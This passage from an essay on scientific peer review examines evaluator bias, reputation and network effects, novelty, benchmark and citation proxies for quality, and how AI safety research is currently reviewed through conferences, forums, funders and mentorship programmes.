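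Generalists and panels on subjects of wide interest, such as environment and society, respected disciplinary boundaries less than specialists did and relied more openly on general arguments and intuition. Members of the science panels cared more about applying the same criteria to every proposal. Lamont and Huutoniemi compare the science panels to a court in which members present a case to a jury, and the social science and humanities panels to a democratic deliberation.

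Strategic voting and the trading of support seemed less common when panels rated proposals than when they ranked them, and less common when they advised the funder than when they made the decision. Ranking probably gives members something to trade because raising one proposal always lowers another, whereas two proposals can both receive a rating of 5. Funders may want both ratings and rankings, though. According to the Research Council of Finland's *How applications are reviewed*, its panels now write a report on each application and also rank those with the best ratings.

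This comparison is exploratory. The American and Finnish panels differed in country, subject and procedure, so it is hard to tell which difference produced which behaviour. The finding about overlapping expertise is still plausible, and it is the one that matters most for AI safety. Everyone on a panel of AI safety researchers could claim to be an expert, as on a single-discipline panel, but they would lack the common standard that helps such a panel settle its arguments. The panel could let each school judge its own proposals, as if it were a separate discipline, but outsiders would then have little standing to object.

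Lamont (2013), in *Revisiting How Professors Think across National and Occupational Contexts*, discusses a warning from Valiente, who had served as an evaluator in Spain. Valiente feared that the second rule could protect favouritism in a small research community like Spain's, where disinterested reviewers are hard to find. A panellist who openly favours a close associate can say that outsiders do not understand the field, and colleagues who follow the rule will hesitate to object. Lamont accepts that her rules depend on American conditions, including a very large research community. A young field in which most reviewers know most applicants looks more like Valiente's case.

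### What panellists meant by originality

Reviewers who use the same word may still be applying different criteria. Guetzkow and colleagues collected 217 remarks in which panellists called something original, and classified them by what was new about the work. About 29 per cent of the statements they analysed were not about proposals, since panellists also described their own research or their students'. The percentages below are shares of remarks, not of panellists:

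| What was original | Humanities | History | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 33% | 43% | 18% |
| Data | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Theory | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Topic | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Method | 4% | 8% | 27% |
| Results | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| Understudied area | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| Number of remarks | 89 | 61 | 67 |

An original approach is a new question, perspective or argument, which is more general than a particular theory or technique. A humanist might praise a feminist reading of Albert Camus as original because no one has read him that way before. A social scientist looking for a new research design would find nothing original in the same proposal. If the form has one box for originality, the two could enter very different scores even if they read the proposal equally carefully. These remarks are some of the best direct evidence for Lee's point about novelty.

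Even the same category could mean different things in different disciplines. By "data", social scientists generally meant sets of numbers, historians meant archival documents, and humanists meant things such as texts, paintings or music. Very few of the remarks were about new results, partly because most were about research that nobody had done yet.

A chi-square test gives a probability below 0.001 that differences this large would arise by chance, but it treats every remark as independent, and many came from the same people. Guetzkow and colleagues call the findings suggestive for this reason and because some of the numbers are small, such as the 18 remarks behind the 27 per cent for method. They report that regression analyses supported the pattern. Social scientists may also have read more proposals with new methods, in which case the table partly reflects what applicants proposed. Guetzkow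 and colleagues reply that this too would show what a discipline values.

Panellists also used criteria that were not on any form. Lamont and Guetzkow list elegance, signs of a cultivated education, and the fit between theory and data. Fit is close to an ordinary standard of rigour, since evidence that cannot bear on a theory will not test it. Elegance is more doubtful, because it can be a sign of expensive schooling as well as of clear thinking.

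Such criteria may matter most to people outside the applicant's field. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, suggested that panellists rely on "interactional expertise", the ability to discuss a field competently without practising it. Lamont (2010), in *Response*, doubts this and argues that panellists, as writers and scholars, are judging skills they have themselves. If she is right, good writing helps a proposal with every panellist, but only one or two can tell whether its central idea is good. In a preliminary count by Guetzkow and colleagues, panellists mentioned clarity 212 times and carefulness 46 times.

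Panellists also judged the applicant's character. In 99 of 240 remarks about originality or the lack of it, they connected it with moral qualities, describing original applicants as courageous or independent and unoriginal ones as lazy or trendy. The applicant's determination is relevant when a funder is paying for work that does not exist yet. But a panellist who infers courage from a few pages may only be responding to a style of writing, and an outsider may mistake a specialist's normal technical terms for vanity.

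### Does a fair panel find the best work?

Almost all the panellists thought that their deliberations had been fair and that their panel had identified the best proposals, but their belief that the process was fair is not evidence that it identified the best proposals. After the row over the philosophy proposal, the programme officer joined the political theorist, who was sitting alone at lunch, listened to his argument again and assured him that it would not happen a second time. The theorist came away feeling that fair deliberation was still possible, although the decision stood and he still thought it was wrong.

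A panel could follow every rule and still choose badly. If the specialist on each topic preferred fashionable work and everyone else politely deferred, the awards would go to fashionable work, though no member would feel excluded.

Interviewing panellists also favours a positive answer. They are successful academics whom programme officers selected partly for their social skills. According to Lamont, many hoped that serving would strengthen their reputation for fair-mindedness. The book's introduction, published online by HuffPost as *Opening the Black Box of Peer Review*, leaves open whether people who never apply or are never asked to review would share the panellists' opinion.

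Lamont herself does not make this mistaken inference. She calls herself "agnostic" about the fairness of peer review as a whole, and thinks no evidence could settle the question. She does argue that belief in the system makes it fairer, because people who trust it spend many hours reading applications and restrain their self-interest. It is plausible that belief improves effort and honesty, but it cannot give a panel knowledge that its members lack, and it may make members less willing to look for failures. Lamont's pessimism about evidence also seems too strong. Researchers can give the same proposals to a second panel, or follow successful and unsuccessful applicants over time. Neither method would measure every kind of excellence, but either could show that a panel's confidence was misplaced.

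### Taste and expertise

Lamont argues that taste and expertise cannot be cleanly separated. Scholars learn what is new in a field by reading it for many years, and in doing so they usually come to prefer some kinds of work. Economists on the panels tended to think that excellence lies in the proposal, while English scholars thought that the evaluator helps to create it. Lamont is closer to the English scholars, describing excellence as a "collective accomplishment" that arises when panellists interpret a proposal's features and persuade each other of its value.

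Other researchers have described the influence of reviewers' own commitments more harshly, as "favouritism for the familiar" (Porter and Rossini 1985) and "cognitive particularism" (Travis and Collins 1991). Lamont and Guetzkow cite both terms but reject a simple division between biased and unbiased evaluation. Lamont concedes much of the criticism, writing in the HuffPost extract that evaluators often define excellence as "what speaks most to me", which is often close to "what is most like me". This can give leading institutions and dominant schools a disproportionate share of the money. She also found that the same evaluators were firmly committed to rewarding the strongest proposal.

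The critics' objection applies even to sincere panellists, because they will still find strengths more easily in familiar work when they look for the strongest proposal. But familiarity is also part of what makes someone an expert. The anthropologist could tell that the fieldwork was thin by her discipline's standards only because she knew the discipline's work so well. When a specialist praises a proposal from their own school, an interview cannot show how much of the praise comes from better understanding and how much from liking that kind of work. Separating the two requires experiments that vary how close the reviewer is to the work, or later evidence about whether the praise was deserved.

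## Substitutes for a shared standard and whether they predict later results

Reviewers without an agreed standard can still see who wrote a paper, how close it is to their own work, how new it looks and how its numbers compare with earlier ones. They can use any of these as a proxy for quality, which is harder to see. Experimenters can measure how strongly reviewers respond to some proxies by changing the proxy and keeping the work the same. Finding out whether reviewers are right to respond that way takes longer, because someone has to wait to see how the work turns out.

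### Author reputation

In a notorious test of reputation, Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, chose 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, each from a different leading journal. They replaced the names of the researchers and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed, each recognizing a different article. The other nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

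Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under their real names, so their result doesn't show that the original names had got these articles accepted. The journals normally rejected 80 per cent of submissions. At that rate they would reject at least eight of nine papers 44 per cent of the time, so a nearly random process could easily have produced the result. If the journals were as consistent as the NeurIPS committees, each of which rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, eight or more rejections would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. In that case something else worked against the articles, perhaps the missing reputation or the age of the findings, which were about two years older and looked less new.

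Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran a larger experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two halves, one that saw the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and one that did not (double-blind review). Every paper went to two reviewers from each half. When reviewers could see who wrote a paper, the odds that they recommended acceptance were 1.63 times as high for famous authors, 1.58 times as high for top universities and 2.10 times as high for top companies. For a paper with a 40 per cent chance of being recommended by a double-blind reviewer, these multipliers raise the chance to about 52, 51 and 58 per cent. The experiment ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it does not show how many final decisions would have changed.

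The main objection to this analysis is that it can find bias where none exists, as Stelmakh, Shah and Singh showed in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019). To test whether fame made a difference between equally good papers, Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from the average score of its two double-blind reviewers. Those reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.37, which gives the average a reliability of 0.54, so nearly half of its variation is noise. If famous authors tend to write better papers, their fame carries information about quality that the average misses. Suppose fame correlates with true quality at 0.4. After an adjustment for the average score, fame would still predict quality about half as strongly as before, and the analysis would count this as bias. In simulations by Stelmakh and colleagues, the test could report a nonexistent bias half the time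 or more, although its designers had set that risk at 5 per cent.

The two halves of the reviewer pool also did not receive their papers at random. Reviewers who saw the names volunteered for 22 per cent fewer papers and preferred those from top institutions, so some may have been reviewing papers by authors whose work they already liked. Stelmakh and colleagues argue only that the analysis could not establish bias, not that the reviewers were unbiased.

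A later experiment avoids both problems because every reviewer read the same paper. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. In the three groups that give the cleanest comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript named Smith, Inoua or nobody:

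| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings on all six questions about the paper, including whether the data supported its conclusions. Scoring rigour and importance separately would therefore not have stopped reputation from affecting the rigour score.

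This is strong evidence that names can change reviews, but it comes from one paper and two names that differed extremely in fame. The names may also have suggested different ages or national origins. But in an older experiment on 1,498 economics papers, summarised by Tomkins and colleagues, authors at middling institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were, and authors at top institutions did not.

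It can be reasonable for a reviewer to give weight to an author's reputation. If a reviewer's own reading has a reliability of 0.34, the best estimate of quality puts about a third of the weight on that reading and two thirds on what the reviewer had reason to expect beforehand, and the author's record is a sensible basis for that expectation. The less a reviewer can tell from the paper, the more weight the record deserves, so reviewers in a field without shared standards have more reason than physicists to consider who wrote the paper.

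If three reviewers all raise their scores by the same amount because an author has a Nobel Prize, averaging the scores reduces the reviewers' individual errors but not the shared increase. The three opinions are therefore less independent than they seem to the editor. An editor who wants to use reputation can hide authors' names from the reviewers and consider the author's record once, at the end. That may be difficult in a small field, where reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper. Tomkins and colleagues cite a study in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers with 40 to 50 per cent accuracy, rising to 80 per cent for authors with at least 100 earlier publications.

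### Closeness to the reviewer's own work

Critics who observed British committees that awarded research grants coined the term "cognitive particularism" to describe a preference for familiar ideas. They argued that this preference affects the direction of science more than favours between friends do. The two are hard to separate, because researchers often work with people who think as they do.

In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) analysed reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at PLOS ONE, a journal that reviews work only for soundness. They counted the steps of co-authorship between each reviewer and the authors. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), scores were about 0.11 points higher for each step closer. Reviewers two steps away were also more generous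 than those farther away, although neither group had much to gain by doing the authors a favour.

Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore attribute much of the effect to schools of thought, meaning groups of researchers who share theories and methods as well as co-authors. Differences in taste about importance or novelty are a less likely explanation, since the journal tells reviewers to ignore both. Reviewers still agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.19. Asking them only about soundness evidently does not keep them away from disputed questions, though its supporters might hope it would.

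The study has no independent measure of quality, so it cannot show whether close reviewers were too kind or distant ones too harsh. The reviewers also were not assigned at random. Authors tend to nominate reviewers who are close to them, and may choose people they expect to like the paper.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise.

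The two results may be compatible because the researchers measured different kinds of closeness. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close reviewers were to the subject, and a specialist will notice faults that an outsider misses. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how close reviewers were to the authors, and a reviewer may consider a fault minor when the author shares their approach. In the invented example from the first section, someone who studies the inside of language models is more likely than a theorist to ask for the missing check, but may forgive its absence in a paper from an allied group. Neither study measured both kinds of closeness, so this explanation is a guess.

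Many journals and funders exclude an author's collaborators and former supervisors from reviewing. If Teplitskiy and colleagues are right, this removes only part of the bias, because people two or three steps away in the author's professional network can belong to the same school of thought. They recommend choosing reviewers from separate professional networks, and Kraemer similarly advises drawing on many specialties.

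### Novelty and divided reviewers

Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators marked down highly novel proposals. Journal reviewers do not seem to mark down finished papers for novelty. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of 49 journals, found little connection overall between a paper's novelty and reviewers' recommendations. At the journals of the physics publisher IOP, reviewers were 5.8 per cent more likely to give a positive recommendation to the most novel fifth of papers than to the least novel fifth. One plausible reason is that proposed research may still fail, whereas a finished paper already has its results.

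A funder can also put novel work at a disadvantage by how it combines scores, even if no reviewer dislikes novelty. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) examined the NIH's practice of ranking applications mainly by their average score. Suppose that 9 is the best possible score, that every reviewer gives a modest proposal 7, and that half the reviewers give a bold one 9 and half give it 4. The modest proposal wins by 7 to 6.5, although no reviewer is enthusiastic about it.

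Carson and colleagues asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants what they would do in the funder's place. Each participant repeatedly ranked four real project abstracts, which came with 30 invented reviewers' scores. On average, participants accepted a mean score 0.1 points lower in return for an increase of 1 in the variance. The bold proposal has a variance of 6.25, which is worth 0.625 points at that rate, so it would win by 7.125 to 7. Participants who worked close to a project's subject preferred divided scores more strongly. But participants who had to cut a portfolio after a budget reduction dropped the more divisive projects.

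Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to their own invented scores and to three sets of expert scores from two earlier studies. The new rule reversed about 5 per cent of funding decisions on average, or 10 per cent when it used the preferences of participants closest to the subject.

The experiment shows what scientists say they would fund, but not whether divisive projects turn out better. Checking that would require individual reviewers' scores for real grants, which the NIH has not been willing to release. Disagreement is also hard to measure with few reviewers. If scores are roughly normally distributed, an estimate of the variance from 30 reviewers has a standard error of about a quarter of the true value. With three reviewers, a more common number, the standard error is as large as the variance, so a funder that rewarded disagreement among them would mostly be rewarding chance.

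In a field with competing schools, divided scores are an even weaker sign of promise. An ordinary proposal from one school will get divided scores whenever the panel includes reviewers from a rival school. A funder would learn more from reading the reviewers' reports than from the variance in their scores, because one reviewer's objection to the word "mechanism" and another's failure to open the appendix can produce the same variance.

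### Benchmark scores

Machine learning researchers compare methods using benchmarks, a proxy for quality that many fields lack. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers from rival schools of thought can run the same test and get about the same score, so a benchmark result is less open to dispute than an impression of novelty.

For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. They counted an idea as the winner if it did better than its rival on most of the benchmarks. They compared only ideas tested in the same paper, because two papers may use different settings, and they left out ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. People then checked whether higher or lower scores were better, which can depend on the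 paper's aim. For example, a high rate of successful attacks is a good result in a paper about getting past a language model's safeguards but a bad one in a paper about defending them. The share of wrong labels fell from 11 per cent in the first round of cross-checking to 2.5 per cent in the last.

A benchmark therefore shows only which method scores higher on particular tests under particular conditions. Counting wins also ignores their size, so a method that wins narrowly on three benchmarks and loses badly on two still ranks higher. Comparing methods within one paper keeps the settings equal, but it relies on authors who have a reason to make their own method look good. The tests also need maintenance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) relies on leaderboard records that its authors copied from a website shortly before the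 site shut down.

Reviewers cannot learn from a benchmark whether the quantity it measures is worth improving. In Jha and colleagues' example, reviewers disagree about the value of making a language model state fewer falsehoods, and they would still disagree after seeing its score on a test of truthfulness.

Some papers have no benchmark result. Wen and colleagues used a language model to filter out papers that were not about empirical performance, such as those on "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic. The invented paper about the "I don't know" pattern would probably have been filtered out too. It was meant to explain a behaviour, and no score could show whether it had found a mechanism. If reviewers in a young field prefer papers with benchmark results because those are easier to judge, researchers will have less reason to write papers without them.

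### Do review scores predict citations?

If review scores track quality, work with better scores should be more successful later, and the usual measure of that success is citations. The largest study of this kind is by Li and Agha (2015), and Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents it with annotations. Li and Agha counted the publications that acknowledged each of 137,215 research grants the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008, and the citations those publications received.

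In Li and Agha's study, grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to work with 18.6 per cent fewer citations. A panel could produce this result by reading only the applicants' CVs, so Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, experience and institutions. The difference was still 14.8 per cent, which suggests that the reviewers learned something from the proposals that was not in the CVs.

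The effect is too small to help much in choosing between two applications. The average grant led to 291 citations. A grant with a score one standard deviation worse would be expected to lead to about 248, but the standard deviation between grants was 574. An effect this small can be clear in 137,215 applications but hard to detect in 25, which helps explain how the scores can have some value even though Pier and colleagues found no agreement on 25 strong applications.

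Li and Agha studied only funded grants, because funding helps researchers publish and would distort a comparison with rejected applicants. Their results therefore do not show how good the rejected proposals were. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) refers to many cases in which journals and funders rejected work that later became a citation classic or led to a Nobel Prize. These cases show that reviewers sometimes make serious mistakes, but not how often, because few people count the rejected work that deserved rejection.

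About 1 per cent of the grants in the study had scored in the worse half of all applications, but NIH staff funded them anyway. Among these grants, those with worse scores tended to receive more citations. The staff seem to have had good reasons for overruling panels, which gives some support to Bailar's habit of publishing papers that all his reviewers wanted to reject.

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among the accepted papers. Among the rejected papers that they could trace to a later publication, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

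Part of this difference would arise even if scores were equally informative about every paper. Accepted papers all have high scores, and this narrow range weakens any correlation with other measures. If scores correlated with citations at 0.3 across all submissions, both measures were normally distributed, and the conference accepted the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones. A sample of about 400 accepted papers should usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.15, so the narrow range may not explain the whole difference. In the NIH data, however, scores distinguished best among the top-rated grants, so the conference result does not establish that reviewers in general can recognise only bad work.

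### Ideas rated before and after the work

Funders have to judge research that nobody has done yet. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such judgements predict reviewers' scores for the finished work. They took 43 ideas about how to instruct language models, all of which experts had scored in an earlier study. Researchers had written 19 of the ideas and a language model had written 24. They randomly assigned each idea to a researcher interested in the topic, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and then wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

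| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' ideas, score before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Researchers' ideas, score after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| Correlation between before and after | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Language model's ideas, score before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Language model's ideas, score after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
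| Correlation between before and after | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

The correlations are close to zero but very imprecise. For the 19 researchers' ideas, the correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. Noise in the scores also limits how high the correlations could be. With a reliability of 0.34 per review, three reviews of each idea and four of each project, even a perfect relationship between idea quality and project quality would give a correlation of only about 0.64. The study therefore makes a strong relationship unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

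The averages provide clearer evidence. Reviewers had rated the language model's ideas higher on all four measures, but this advantage disappeared after the work was done. The researchers' ideas then scored slightly higher, though that difference could be due to chance.

The written reviews suggest why. Before the ideas were tested, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed and judged how interesting that success would be. Afterwards, reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some proposals had also promised more than anyone could deliver. One received a high excitement score in large part because it described a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried out the idea used automatic scoring instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized that change. Six of the language model's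 ideas had a human study replaced in this way, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain. Si and colleagues did not allow changes to the core of a method, so an idea should have been about as new after the work as before it. The language model's ideas scored a full point lower for novelty afterward, while the scores for the researchers' ideas barely fell. Perhaps an idea looks more original when its details are still vague, or perhaps disappointing results lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything else. Whatever the cause, the drop is a reason to treat novelty scores in grant review with caution.

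The later scores were still opinions, although reviewers based their effectiveness scores on actual results. Results may also differ for other kinds of research, since all the ideas were small enough for one person to test within three months.

### Why citations are a circular test

Authors who cite a paper usually belong to the same community as its reviewers. Citations therefore reflect what that community later thought of the work, and they can match the reviewers' scores for reasons unrelated to quality.

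A review decision can help bring about the result it seems to predict. Acceptance at a leading conference gives a paper an audience, some of whom will cite it. Li and Agha's study largely avoids this problem, because all the grants it examined were funded and readers of a paper rarely know how a panel scored the grant behind it. Famous applicants may also get better scores and more citations for equally good work. Li and Agha's adjustments should remove much of this effect, but not the part that comes from reputation not reflected in a CV.

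Shared taste is the most difficult problem for a field without standards. Suppose half the variation in review scores comes from how fashionable a topic is and half from reviewers' individual errors, while half the variation in citations comes from the same fashion and half from luck. Scores and citations would then correlate at 0.5, even though neither is related to quality. Adjusting for the author's record would not help, because the fashion depends on the topic, not the author.

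Mature fields have fashions too, but researchers there more often discover when a fashionable idea is wrong. A chemist who relies on a published reaction soon finds out whether it works, and will probably stop using it if it does not. Citations in chemistry therefore partly reflect laboratory results as well as colleagues' opinions. In a field where later authors mostly discuss earlier work without depending on it, a mistaken paper can collect citations for many years.

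Competing schools of different sizes also distort citation comparisons. Suppose one school has 900 researchers, another has 100, and each cites only its own members. The average paper receives the same number of citations in both, because the larger school has nine times as many papers as well as nine times as many people citing them. But the best-known paper in the larger school can collect nine times as many citations as the best-known paper in the smaller one. A follow-up study that looked for highly cited "hits" would find nearly all of them in the larger school, and reviewers who favoured that school would appear to be good at predicting hits.

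Other signs of later success can be circular in the same way. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiles forecasting questions about research, including which papers will attract the most citations and which will win conference awards. The answers are easy to check once the results are known, but the paper describes both citations and awards as imperfect proxies for the quality of an idea. Awards are the more circular of the two because they are themselves decided by peer review. Reader votes have similar weaknesses. In *Publishing Without Journals*, Lorig (2026) proposes replacing journals with an open archive where researchers comment and vote on papers, but concedes that votes may follow prominence and measure agreement rather than truth.

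### Outcomes that opinion does not decide

Experimental results can go against what nearly everyone in a field expected. Wen and colleagues tested whether experts could predict them. They showed 45 of the harder pairs of ideas, without the results, to 25 researchers, most of whom had published on the topic they judged. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote picked the better-performing idea in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), no better than chance. Even the best predictor on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues could identify only after seeing the answers, was right just 60 per cent of the time.

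The experts may have had modest skill, since with a sample of 45 pairs the true accuracy of their majority vote could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 per cent. The results were predictable in principle, because a language model trained on earlier comparisons chose correctly in 77 per cent of a larger set. The experts seem to have treated mathematical complexity as a sign of quality, which was a poor proxy, and they often chose the more complex idea in pairs where it had done worse.

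The individual experts sided with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with the 75.8 per cent agreement they cite for decisions at NeurIPS, but the comparison makes the experts look more united than they were. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would side with the majority 69 per cent of the time.

This is better evidence about reviewers' foresight than any citation count, because the experts' reputations and preferences did not influence which idea scored higher. But it covers only part of a reviewer's task, since a reviewer who could predict every benchmark result would still have to decide which problems are worth solving.

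A few other outcomes depend only partly on the opinions of academic colleagues. A replication, in which other researchers repeat an experiment, can fail even if the field admired the original, although people may disagree about whether the repetition was close enough. A computer can check a formal proof regardless of who wrote it, but it cannot determine whether the theorem is relevant to the problem that motivated it. Patents depend partly on people who hope to use an invention. In the NIH data, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 14 per cent fewer patents that built on the grant, so the scores predicted something besides academic approval.

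These tests suit work that makes a definite claim about something researchers can already observe. In AI safety, researchers can test a method for detecting deception on examples in which they know a model is deceiving them. They may be unable to test an argument about the behavior of much more capable systems until those systems exist, and by then the decisions it was meant to inform may already have been made. In consciousness science, researchers can test a theory's predictions about which brain activity accompanies an experience that people report. But if a creature cannot report its experiences, researchers have no agreed result against which to check whether it has any.

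Conceptual work usually has no outcome of this kind. When Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals of alignment, no experiment can show that three is the right number. Global priorities researchers who compare the value of helping people now with helping people in the distant future will not live to see most of the consequences. Reviewers can still check such work for contradictions and false factual premises. Beyond that, the later evidence is mostly whether other researchers find the work useful, which is again the judgement of the same community.

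## How AI safety and two other young fields arrange review

AI safety researchers can send a paper to a machine learning conference, post it on a forum, or show it privately to people they trust. Funders and mentors also judge their work when they decide whom to support. Some researchers found these forms of review inadequate and opened a journal in 2026. People in consciousness science and global priorities research also lack a shared standard of quality and have tried other remedies.

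### Conferences and forums

Machine learning conferences come closest to ordinary peer review. Several strangers read each paper, and acceptance counts as a publication. The NeurIPS experiments showed that the decisions are inconsistent, but AI safety researchers complain more about speed and expertise. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, another safety organisation, says that most people have already seen the big papers on Twitter by then.

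Conferences also assign all their reviewers at once. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave this as a reason for dropping its yearly deadline in October, because such assignments depend on who is available and not necessarily on who is an expert. Reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding them, is more settled than alignment, so the problem is not confined to young fields. It is probably worse for alignment authors, since few conference reviewers know their literature.

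Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, a public forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Readers comment and vote, and the votes add up to a score called karma. The post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) received 416 points on LessWrong, a separate score of 137 on the Alignment Forum, and 100 comments. Few conference papers get that much discussion. But a score does not show whether readers voted for the argument, the author or the conclusion. Attention is also very uneven, and the founders of the new Alignment Journal observe that only the most popular informal work tends to get deep expert review.

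To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must first win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. The rule keeps out a lot of poor work, but it also recreates the regress of the first reviewers, because a school of thought that had no members at the start can enter only if members from other schools like its work.

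LessWrong users also reassess older posts each year in the LessWrong Review. They nominate posts that are at least a year old, take a preliminary vote, write reviews and vote again, and the site then features the top fifty or so. LessWrong hopes this judges lasting value better than karma does, according to a note on the page of *Announcing ILIAD theoretical AI alignment conference*. It probably does to some extent, since voters have had time to see whether anyone used an idea. However, many of them also cast the original karma votes, so any blind spot they share will remain. The site also links to prediction markets on the outcome, one of which gave evhub's post a 25 per cent chance of reaching the top fifty. These markets forecast the vote, so they reproduce any flaws in it.

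### Funders and mentors

Funders and mentors often judge people before there is any work to review. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which started in September 2026, pays outside researchers for almost five months. It selects them for research ability, technical judgement and the ability to carry out a project, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Applicants need letters of reference but no particular academic credentials. OpenAI also prefers empirical and technically strong work, so its selection favours one side of the dispute over standards.

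Research groups often rely on references and acquaintance where other fields would rely on reviews. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants to the research group Dovetail, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows, because he has to check a stranger from scratch. This is sensible for a small team, but if every team does it, outsiders who might notice the field's mistakes will have trouble getting in.

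MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, received about twenty times as many applications as three years earlier, and according to Transformer it is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. If selectors resemble the NeurIPS committees, they will agree less about which candidates are the very best than about which belong in the top half. TASTE tests how well experienced researchers can make this kind of judgement about safety proposals.

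Large funders have a similar influence. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, offered founders of AI safety projects up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that exceptional teams with a strong track record could get more. A track record is useful evidence, but it partly reflects what earlier funders liked. One critic, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how networks work inside) to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The general worry about funders' influence is reasonable, because work that a funder refuses may never be done, whereas a paper that a conference rejects already exists.

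At companies, staff outside research may also review papers. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. This is one person's account of one company, but it suggests that if a company doesn't publish a paper, that is weak evidence about the paper's quality.

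### A call for reviews of alignment posts

During the LessWrong Review of posts from 2021, one of the site's organisers asked alignment researchers to review alignment posts, of which users had nominated 88. Many people in the field had told the organiser they wanted more review. The organiser hesitated to create an official, central process because the field was pre-paradigmatic, which made shared standards of quality hard to set, and because the organiser did not have time to maintain one. The existing yearly review could serve as a trial.

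One alignment researcher doubted that this would help. The researcher often found alignment posts conceptually confused or lacking arguments for their points, but thought reviewers could fix these problems only if they reasoned better than the authors. The researcher also expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing, when comments on the details would be more useful.

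Someone then suggested splitting the review into two parts, one on the work's importance and one on its details. In the invented example from the first section, this would let Ito and Brandt record their different views of the paper's importance in one part and still tell the authors about missing checks in the other. It would help less with Cole, whose objection to the word "mechanism" is about the details but also determines whether the paper has achieved anything.

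The doubtful researcher replied that academic reviewers already do both parts but spend most of their effort on the details. They can judge importance quickly because they usually only need to confirm that the paper is new and addresses a problem their field already considers important. Alignment reviewers have no agreed set of important problems, so separating the two parts on a form makes their disagreement easier to see but doesn't shorten the argument about importance.

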